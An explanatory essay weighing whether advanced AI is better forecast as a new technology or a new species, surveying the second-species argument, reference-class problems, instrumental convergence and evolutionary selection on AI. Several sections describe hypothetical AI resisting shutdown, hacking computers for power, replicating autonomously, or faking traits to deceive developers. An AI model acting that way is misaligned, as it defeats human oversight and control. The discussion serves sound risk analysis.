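# New Technology or New Species: Which Past Cases Best Predict the Risk from Advanced AI

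## The two comparisons and the terms they need

In debates about risk, "advanced AI" usually means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, perhaps better than people can. No society has lived with such systems long enough to show how often they cause catastrophes. Forecasters therefore look for similar past events, but they disagree about which events are similar. Some compare AI with inventions such as the car, the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor. Others compare it with the arrival of a more capable species or population, such as the spread of modern humans into regions where Neanderthals already lived.

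*AI is Both* uses two comparisons to judge how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, but puts no number on the risk under either. If AI is like cars and aviation, the danger looks manageable. A new technology causes accidents, the accidents serve as warnings, and people eventually settle on rules they can live with. The rules may be poor. Societies accept a surprisingly high number of road deaths, and they have probably regulated nuclear power so heavily that they lost some of its benefits. Even so, people kept control of both technologies. The second comparison draws on a TED talk by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who called AI "a new species". The last intelligent species to arrive was *Homo sapiens*, and its arrival went badly for many of the species already there, although researchers still debate how far it explains the end of the Neanderthals.

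People who hold the new-technology view think that past inventions such as cars and nuclear reactors, which people adopted, adapted to and governed, best predict what AI will do. Others hold the new-species view, that the best guide is what happened when a more capable species or population arrived, as in the case of the Neanderthals.

### Reference classes, base rates and outcomes

A car insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old cannot know how this driver will behave next year, so it looks at other 19-year-old drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new event. Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 of them made a claim last year. The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class, is then 8%. If the insurer had looked instead at everyone who drives the same model of car, and found 30 claims per 1,000 drivers,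 its starting estimate for the same teenager would have been 3%.

Forecasters call this method the outside view. An inside view starts from how the particular case works. The insurer might ride with the teenager, watch how they brake and take corners, and estimate the chance of a crash from that. With AI, an inside view would start from how developers train a system, what goals it might pursue and who could switch it off.

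The base rate also depends on what the insurer counts, since scratched bumpers are far more common than fatal crashes. The same is true when a newcomer (the arriving species, population or AI) meets an incumbent, the one already there. Three outcomes need separate names:

- **Extinction** is the death of every member of a species. For humans it is the narrowest of the outcomes under discussion.
- **Displacement** means that the newcomer takes the incumbent's land, resources or power, whether or not the incumbent dies out. Many Native American peoples lost most of their land to European settlers and have living descendants.
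- **Loss of control** means that humans survive but no longer decide the main course of events.

People could lose control of AI without any attack. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, describes one way this could happen. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions to them, and eventually humans are no longer in control. In another scenario on the list, events move too fast for people to make considered choices about them. In this literature, an existential risk is a threat of either human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so the term can cover a future in which nobody dies.

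A base rate for one of these outcomes cannot be used for another. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. Many of those countries would count as cases of displacement but not of extinction.

### The second-species argument

The best-known argument for the new-species view is the second-species argument, according to which more capable AI would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In paraphrase, it runs:

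1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, and they get it because they are more cognitively capable.
2. Therefore, if another "species" turns up that is more cognitively capable than humans, humans will no longer control what happens in the future, and most of what would have made that future valuable will be lost.
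3. AI will take over from humans the position of the most cognitively capable "species".

If all three hold, control will pass from people to AI, and what follows will be worth far less than it could have been. "Species" is in quotation marks because the argument doesn't require AI to be alive or to reproduce, only to replace humans as the most capable.

Each step needs a different kind of support. Step 1 is a claim about natural history, and step 3 is a forecast about technology. Step 2 applies the past to the future, so it depends on the choice of reference class. It also joins a claim about control to a claim about value. The first could be true without the second, since humans might lose control to something that then treated them well. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a later version that drops the claim about value and concludes only that AI will dominate humans.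 This version also attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", which allows for the fact that people hunt, farm and fight in groups.

Neither version of the second-species argument has a premise about what goals AI systems will have. That premise belongs to a separate argument on the same list, about "competent non-aligned agents". Its steps are that people will build systems that pursue goals on their own, that nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to achieve them. This is an inside view, because it rests on how developers make AI. The second-species argument relies on the precedent and doesn't specify a mechanism, which makes it short but open to objections about whether the precedent fits.

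### From Butler to Carlsmith

The idea is much older than electronic computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, later known for the novel *Erewhon*. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its ideas to machines. He wrote that machines were a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever to the great steamships, and that their usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among animals. He asked which creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it themselves.

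Butler predicted loss of control without extinction. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before, because machines would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is unclear how much of this he meant. *Erewhon* has a chapter on the same theme, and in a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the chapter's theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed the idea "for mere fun".

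Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up the thought in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one, he said that a machine that can think might think better than people do. Even if people kept control of it by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would, as a species, feel "greatly humbled". Pigs or rats could in theory overtake humanity too, but people don't worry about that because it would take millions of years. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the other talk, he said that machines would not die and could improve one another's thinking. He expected them to take control at some stage, and he cited *Erewhon*.

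Much of the present wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to their brains. He argued that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, and that a superintelligence (a machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence) would put humans in the gorillas' position. The one advantage he allowed humans is that they make the first move. In a talk the following year, quoted by AI Impacts, he answered the objection that people could always use the off switch. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off, but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

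Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its most familiar name. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he called it the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Gorillas, he said in an interview that the NZ Herald published, have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The phrase has lasted, and the programme note for a December 2025 podcast interview with Russell, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, lists the gorilla problem first among its topics.

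Other writers have made the argument depend on different conditions. In a 2019 passage that AI Impacts reproduces, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better) would make humans "the second most intelligent species on the planet". He expected the more intelligent party to end up in control unless someone found a reliable way to prevent it. His 2020 version includes an explicit condition about motives, saying that humanity might lose control if AI systems become better than people at the tasks that keep people in control and also "don't want to obey us". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, emphasized rivalry. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that the best course for humans was to merge with the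 machines.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduced the argument to two lines in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He wrote that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that "that's scary". He called this "very far from airtight logic" and said he uses it as an aid to intuition when he has only two sentences. He had the same reservation about comparing AI to aliens on their way to Earth, because with AI, people get to build the aliens. He also regretted how much the terms "tool" and "competitor" leave out. He wrote that meeting a new kind of mind is a reason for wonder and care as well as fear, and that some AI systems may turn out to be fellow creatures.

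### AI as a population

All these versions assume that AI will be more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky dropped that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that AI reaches only the human level, so that one system can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and asked how many such systems there would be.

The answer turns on a difference in cost. Developers need far more computing power to train a system than to run it, and once training ends, the computers are free for other work. So:

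*number of copies that can run for a year = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year*

Karnofsky took estimates for both quantities from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and assumed the system would arrive around 2036. Dividing them gives several hundred million copies. By his count, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A later arrival would make the numbers larger. The copies could then add to their own number by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thought their "population" could quickly reach billions.

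He argued in the piece that a population of that size could defeat humanity if it coordinated against us. He did not argue that AI systems would want to attack anyone. He asked readers to picture a huge and fast-growing group of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He reasoned that most people would worry about that group even though it had no bodies on Earth. He gave a similar reply to those who expect rival companies and governments to keep one another's AI systems in check. If the systems shared goals that differed from human ones and were willing to cooperate, he argued, the outcome would depend on how the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

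The population version compares AI to a large new group of capable people, so its precedents are contacts between human societies. The outcomes of those contacts depended on numbers, weapons, disease and organisation. The Europeans who reached the Americas, for example, had no better brains than the people they met, whereas humans and gorillas differ in what their brains can do.

In a milder form of the comparison, the newcomers compete with people for jobs. The World Economic Forum (2022) opened its page on a video interview with Russell by asking how many people would still have their jobs if technology gave everyone on Earth a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing.

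### AI as an invention

People who hold the new-technology view instead expect AI to follow the path of earlier inventions: people put it to use, some misuse it, accidents happen, and laws and habits catch up. The effects may still be very large. The view's best-known defenders are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, still running in June 2026, describes AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". *AI is Both* also attributes the view to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, has moved in the same direction. In a September 2025 post reproduced in New Savanna (2025), he wrote that talk of future AI as "a different species" with its own goals feels like a category error. He said he used to find that picture more convincing and did not rule it out, but he added that "agents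 can still be tools".

A person can hold both views. *AI is Both* argues that the new-species outcome may be the less likely of the two, but would be so large that societies should prepare for it anyway. The technology investor Elad Gil, in *AI Safety: Technology vs Species Threats*, applies the two views to different periods. He thinks the tool view is probably right in the short run. AI might help someone hack a power grid or design a virus, and many people might die, but in the worst case humanity could shut down every data centre and start again.

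In the long run, Gil expects two developments to bring about competition between species. One is AI that writes its own code and produces improved copies of itself. Natural selection would then favour the copies that gather the most computing power and energy. The other is robotics good enough for machines to build their own factories. Until then, AI would need people to do its physical work and would be in trouble if they died, much as Butler had said of the steam engine.

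## Whether logic can pick the right reference class

An insurer estimating a teenage driver's risk can start from 8%, the rate for drivers of that age, or 3%, the rate for drivers of that car. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A single event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the rules of probability do not determine which one to use. Advanced AI raises the same problem because it would be a new technology and might also be like a new, more capable species.

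### One man under three descriptions

The Victorian logician John Venn asked whether an imaginary John Smith would live another year. He supposed that 98 in 100 men aged 30 do, as do 90 in 100 residents of India, but only 20 in 100 men with cancer. If Smith belongs to all three groups, his chance of surviving the year is 98%, 90% or 20%, depending on which group we use. All three figures can be accurate for their groups, and they conflict only when someone uses them to predict what will happen to Smith.

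When one class lies inside another, a reasonable rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, as Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, advised. Smith is an animal, a man and a man of 30, and people in the narrower classes are more like him. But Venn had already seen that each added detail also leaves fewer people in the class, until it contains only Smith. He therefore advised widening the class until the extra cases no longer make up for the loss of resemblance.

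The rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). Smith is a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go. Figures for consumptive Englishmen would settle the question, but Venn supposed that there were none. In practice, he thought, people would use the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. He pointed out that this choice depends on knowing something about disease and can't be derived from the two statistics alone.

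The choice between the new-technology view and the new-species view has the same form as Smith's. Inventions and more capable newcomers are overlapping classes, and a forecaster would want figures for inventions that were also more capable newcomers. History has few candidates. States and corporations may come closest, since people created them and they can do things that no individual can. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, includes them for roughly that reason. But states and corporations consist of people, so it is hard to say how much of their power humans no longer control.

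The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem also arises under the other interpretations of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief, which seems to need no reference class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his work and locates the difficulty in deciding which facts should constrain a belief. For example, a doctor who is 80% confident that Smith will die needs a reason to be 80% confident rather than 2%.

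Statistical methods do better when there are many predictions to make. An insurer with thousands of policies can compare ways of grouping drivers and keep the one that best predicts claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. The first arrival of AI more capable than humans would be such a case.

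### Why forecasters start from base rates anyway

Despite this, many forecasters look for a base rate first, because people who reason only from the details of their own plans tend to predict badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), describes two experiments that show this. In the first, people who wrote down exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In the second, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline and completed them one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished that one day before the deadline too.

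In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. As a result, their forecasts stay close to their plans and are too optimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than forecasting from the details of the case at hand, if both methods are applied with equal skill.

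A forecaster who starts from a base rate can still adjust it for other evidence. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman used the example of guessing a woman's height. The guess should start with the average for women in her city and go up on the news that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association gave similar advice in 2005, encouraging planners to compare a project with similar finished ones as well as using their traditional methods.

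Most of this evidence concerns questions where people can find plenty of similar cases and soon learn whether the forecast was right. A student's next essay, for example, is much like the last one. Tetlock has also defended the method for more unusual events. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, but he suggested that forecasters could look at failed negotiations, at countries that withdrew from international agreements, or at forced currency conversions. He offered no rule for choosing among these three classes. Kahneman said that the outside view gives a rough idea of the right answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". He also called the striking accuracy of one such forecast, about his own project, a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. The research gives a good reason to consult past cases, but it can't be used to decide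 whether the right comparison for AI is the arrival of cars or the extinction of the Neanderthals.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote his post partly against the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued from a short list of changes in the speed of growth. According to Yudkowsky's post, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy took 58 years to double at first and now takes about 15. Hanson extrapolated that the next phase of growth would have a doubling time of one or two weeks.

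The extrapolation is loose because the three past transitions sped up growth by very different factors, roughly 150, 270 and 60. Dividing 15 years by each gives anything from three to fourteen weeks. Hanson's list also mixes the two comparisons, since animal brains and humans came with new kinds of creature, whereas people invented farming and industry. This doesn't matter for predicting how fast the economy will grow, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens to the incumbents.

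A LessWrong contributor called "taw" grouped belief in a coming "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the point at which human design was added to evolution. He called the exchange "reference class tennis" and complained that it will be easy to say which class was right only afterwards, when it is too late to use that knowledge for prediction. If one AI system improves itself very fast, people will say it was like the origin of life, and if growth speeds up across the whole economy, they will say it was like farming.

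Yudkowsky's larger complaint was about using the outside view to end an argument. Hanson had written that people usually defend the inside view by explaining why their own case is exceptional. He told readers to expect such "excuses" about the next transition, though he also asked them to keep "a wary open mind". Yudkowsky thought that this still made any argument about how AI works look suspect before anyone had examined it. He argued that the outside view's success with homework could not justify this. A student has completed many similar assignments, and the next will be much like them, but the transitions on Hanson's list are few, differ greatly from one another, and may differ just as much from AI.

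Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people, and that it was unfair to treat one projection as everything he had to say. He also denied that the two methods were sharply distinct. Anyone who reasons about AI has to use general concepts, he wrote, and the issue is how well grounded those concepts are. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson asked him to look at how well others had done when they used those concepts to make predictions.

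Yudkowsky was right that experiments on homework don't show that a handful of economic transitions is a reliable guide to AI. Hanson's question is also fair, because an argument from causes can go wrong unnoticed when its main concepts have never been tested. Yudkowsky himself expected causal reasoning to yield only "weak, vague predictions", which don't supply a probability either.

The same discussion turned briefly to contact with aliens, which is closer to the new-species view. Hanson said the obvious outside view was the record of past contacts. Yudkowsky asked why one should not instead take a trend from that record, with contacts becoming more peaceful as the parties' technology advanced, and extend it to "super-peaceful aliens". His point was that people pick whichever reading supports what they already believe. Even if people agree on a reference class, that may not be enough, since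 an average of past contacts and a trend through them can give opposite forecasts.

Freitas-Groff has answered both of Yudkowsky's complaints. He says that a reference class should start the conversation rather than end it. He finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their base rates can still suggest a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his own collection, the estimates become more worrying as one gives more weight to what humans did to other animals. The comparison doesn't settle how much weight that class deserves, but it helps people who disagree find the source of their disagreement.

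### Whether AI has any reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the new-technology view, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that existential risk from AI has no reference class, because nothing like it has happened before. They call this "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to future ones. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are much harder to predict from past cases, and human extinction from AI is harder still. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster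 is unsure about.

Researchers have no theory that links small AI accidents to the loss of human control in the way they can link small asteroid impacts to catastrophic ones. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they can work out how frequency falls as size increases, and so estimate how often large impacts occur. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests then help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

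Could a forecaster's good record make up for the missing class? Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it couldn't, because the usual scoring rules barely notice when someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and even there their scores hardly differ. For a lowest allowed forecast of ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly:

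- 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score
- 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score

If ε is 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second. The calculation shows that a forecaster could have a good record despite a large exaggeration, but not that forecasters of AI risk are exaggerating.

The argument also limits what its authors can claim. If past events can't supply a probability that AI will cause extinction, the history of cars and nuclear reactors can't show that the probability is low. The authors accept that past inventions offer "qualitative insights", but they also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked in a comment how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The authors put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, but someone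 could accept that principle and still think the danger was large.

People who fear superintelligence sometimes reject comparisons too. When told that earlier inventions did not end in disaster, they answer that a superintelligence would be too different for the record to apply. Critics object that this makes the claim impossible to test, because its defenders can assume enough intelligence to overcome any obstacle and can dismiss any failure by a present-day system on the grounds that the claim is about a future one. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should have even less confidence in a prediction about something unprecedented that rests on argument alone.

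The best reply is that a difference can be real and have consequences that people can check. Nobody could have explained how electricity or television would automate all intellectual work, but with AI there is at least a mechanism to examine. For example, the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off has implications for how they behave in tests. The objection still applies to anyone who accepts only the final outcome as evidence. It also applies to people who cite gorillas as a precedent but dismiss cars because AI is unprecedented, unless they can say which difference rules out cars but not gorillas.

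### Ways to proceed without the right class

If logic can't choose, a forecaster can use several classes and give more weight to those that seem closer to AI. Freitas-Groff does this with new species, past inventions, product defects and other classes, and he calls the results a starting point that people should adjust. Averaging keeps one vivid precedent from deciding the forecast. But the weights come from judgement, so people who disagree about which class to use can still disagree about the weights. The forecaster must also measure the same outcome in every class, since a share of land taken and a share of species wiped out can't sensibly be averaged.

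Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They want forecasters who publish such estimates to explain each one clearly, so that policymakers can judge whether the reasoning is good enough. They think governments should adopt policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They see more use in forecasts about questions that events will settle, such as AI's effects on jobs. Making policy without a risk estimate avoids false precision, and it may be enough for measures that require little sacrifice, but it works less well for those that require a lot. A government deciding whether to delay a powerful system has to judge whether the danger justifies the delay, even if it never states a probability. The reader who questioned their confidence made a related point, that policies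 should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

The remaining approach is to choose the class by cause, as Venn did when he looked at Smith's lungs. A forecaster asks what produced the outcome in each class, then whether AI shares that cause. Gorillas may have lost control of their future because humans are more intelligent, but it may also matter that humans wanted the same land and did not need gorillas to survive. People may have kept control of cars because they made good rules, or because a car has no aims of its own. However, researchers disagree about the causes of many past events, and each extra condition a case must meet leaves fewer cases to learn from. The advantage of this approach is that evidence about AI can change the answer. If AI systems continued to need people to build and repair their hardware, for instance, the fate of the Neanderthals would be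 a weaker guide, because modern humans did not rely on Neanderthals to survive.

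## Which features of AI decide the comparison

According to the second-species argument, superior cognitive ability alone explains what newcomers did to incumbents. If that were enough, AI would belong with the new species as soon as it became more capable than people, regardless of its other features.

### Whether intelligence is enough

Among other animals, the more intelligent species doesn't always dominate. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. Carlsmith (2021) made the same point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

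*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the objection to animals that are a threat. Chimpanzees are smarter than the lions and leopards that live alongside them and sometimes kill them, but this has not put chimpanzees in charge of either. People who cite human power over chimpanzees as evidence that the smarter species wins are therefore relying on a single case. The author, who claims no expertise, suspects that humans differ in kind from all other animals, but considers it an open question whether AI would differ from humans in the same way.

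The people who replied disagreed about what the difference might be. Several thought it was the ability to build up knowledge over generations. One of them argued that a species either does this or doesn't, so AI could only do it faster. Another thought the next great difference might be potential immortality and the ability to copy oneself.

The objection defeats any general rule about intelligence, but the human case remains, and its effects were enormous. Intelligence may matter little until it passes some threshold. Nobody knows whether there is a second threshold above the human level.

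AI Impacts also lists the objection that "cognitive abilities" is too broad. A calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He thinks we can still rank minds that differ in many ways, just as we can say that a mansion is better to live in than a shack. This answers the calculator example, but it doesn't tell us which of these abilities gave humans control, and AI might be better than humans at some of them and worse at others for years. Intelligence alone therefore can't place AI in either class, so we also have to consider six other features.

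### Goals of its own

Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread. If an AI system pursued a goal and planned better than its operators, it could foresee their attempts to stop it and work around them, which no car or reactor has ever done. The comparison to a new species is much stronger if AI has goals that conflict with ours.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI has no reason to want power. Their Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, defines intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured both an instinct to survive and the intelligence that helped them survive. AI systems did not go through natural selection,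 so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun thought that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because humans descend from often violent primates, who used intelligence to gain social rank. We might think differently if we had descended from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, though the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a similar complaint from Pinker, that people project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Zador and LeCun still expected people to make weapons with AI and some workers to lose out, but these are the usual dangers of a technology.

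The main reply is that a machine doesn't need an instinct to seek survival or power if they are useful for its task. In Stuart Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal and acquires more resources. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That might do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it, and it could do both without any urge to dominate.

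People may seem unambitious because power is hard for them to get, and a very capable AI might find it easy. Some people object that most humans are intelligent and don't seek much power. Carlsmith answers that few of them will devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

*Instrumental succession* argues that this reasoning assumes too much, because a system will plan for its own survival only if it already has some self-interest or a fixed final goal, and nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce the drives in question. A coffee-fetching robot does have a final goal, so the critique doesn't refute the argument, but it clarifies which systems the argument applies to. Survival is more useful to a program that spends a year trying to make a company profitable than to one that answers a single question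 and stops. Carlsmith himself treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and accepts that developers might manage to train systems that don't seek power, since developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to.

### Copying and population growth

AI systems that multiply and think much faster than humans look more like a population than a product. Humans need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise and educate one, and the child shares only half of each parent's genome. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts this with AI, which could make perfect copies of itself without limit. Processors also run at least a million times faster than neurons. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, each second would give it the equivalent of 11 days of thought.

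But people copy software all the time, and nobody regards the many copies of a web browser as a rival population. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that GPT-5 exists because people decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

The number of copies matters less than who decides to make them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "autonomous replication" to mean AI systems copying themselves, spreading across computers and adapting to obstacles without human help. Shutting down the developer's servers would not stop a system that could do this reliably. Computer viruses already spread without permission, but most don't vary from copy to copy, so they can't adapt as living things do.

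### Adaptation without human design

Zador and LeCun rely on AI having no evolutionary history. Hendrycks argues that it will acquire one, because natural selection doesn't require genes. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and expects AI to meet them all:

1. **Variation:** individuals differ. Many developers will make many AI systems, and users will adapt them to different tasks.
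2. **Retention:** each version resembles the one before. Developers build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones.
3. **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others. Companies will copy the systems that work best for them.

Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own traits, often at others' expense. Such behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then more willing to mate, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

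With AI, the pressure would come from competition between companies and between countries. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so it will generally perform better, and others will adopt it. Competition also weakens oversight. If a system runs for months without needing correction, a company can save money by no longer checking its work. Systems that are harder to switch off will last longer. Later, when AI systems design their successors, people will have less influence over the designs. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic AI, but he expects less altruistic systems to outcompete it. He accepts that global coordination could prevent this, though it would have to be unprecedented.

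"Selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his case, applies the word to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems. A power loom that put weavers out of work would also be selfish by the first standard. Selection for selfishness in this broad sense would not necessarily produce machines that fight for control.

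Boudry and Friederich object that dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often killed those that attacked people or didn't let them breed. This selection made dogs the opposite of selfish, because the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while people control its reproduction and feral once it escapes that control. They regard AI as domesticated so far. They argue that competition alone doesn't change this, citing aviation, where airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

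An AI that understood which traits its developers were selecting for might fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but they deliberately leave aside instrumental convergence, which could give an AI a motive to deceive without any evolution. They also agree with him that AI could be a grave danger if it went feral and competed for resources.

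The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the abstract of a 2026 paper, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. Boudry replied that the paper overstated how close AI was to the dangerous kind of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a system behaves, and a rare but catastrophic failure may never appear in the tests. Both sides would still treat the loss of human control over reproduction as a warning. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system's ability to evolve has become worrying.

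AI might not evolve the way animals do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could pass on what they have learned and wouldn't have to wait for useful mutations. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), an advanced AI might design a descendant that has little in common with it after a single generation, although people would at first decide which systems received computing power. Boudry and Friederich think that a self-improving AI would plan its own development, so blind selection would have little effect on it. This weakens Hendrycks's argument but gives little support to the new-technology view. If AI planned its successors without human involvement, people would have lost control of it whether or not natural selection played a part.

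### Need for resources that humans use

The second-species argument starts from conflicts over land. AI doesn't need land to grow food, but it runs on electricity and on hardware that takes up space and materials. Carlsmith adds that money, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence would also help an AI achieve a wide variety of goals. People want all of these too, so an AI with goals of its own could compete with us for them even if it wasn't hostile to us.

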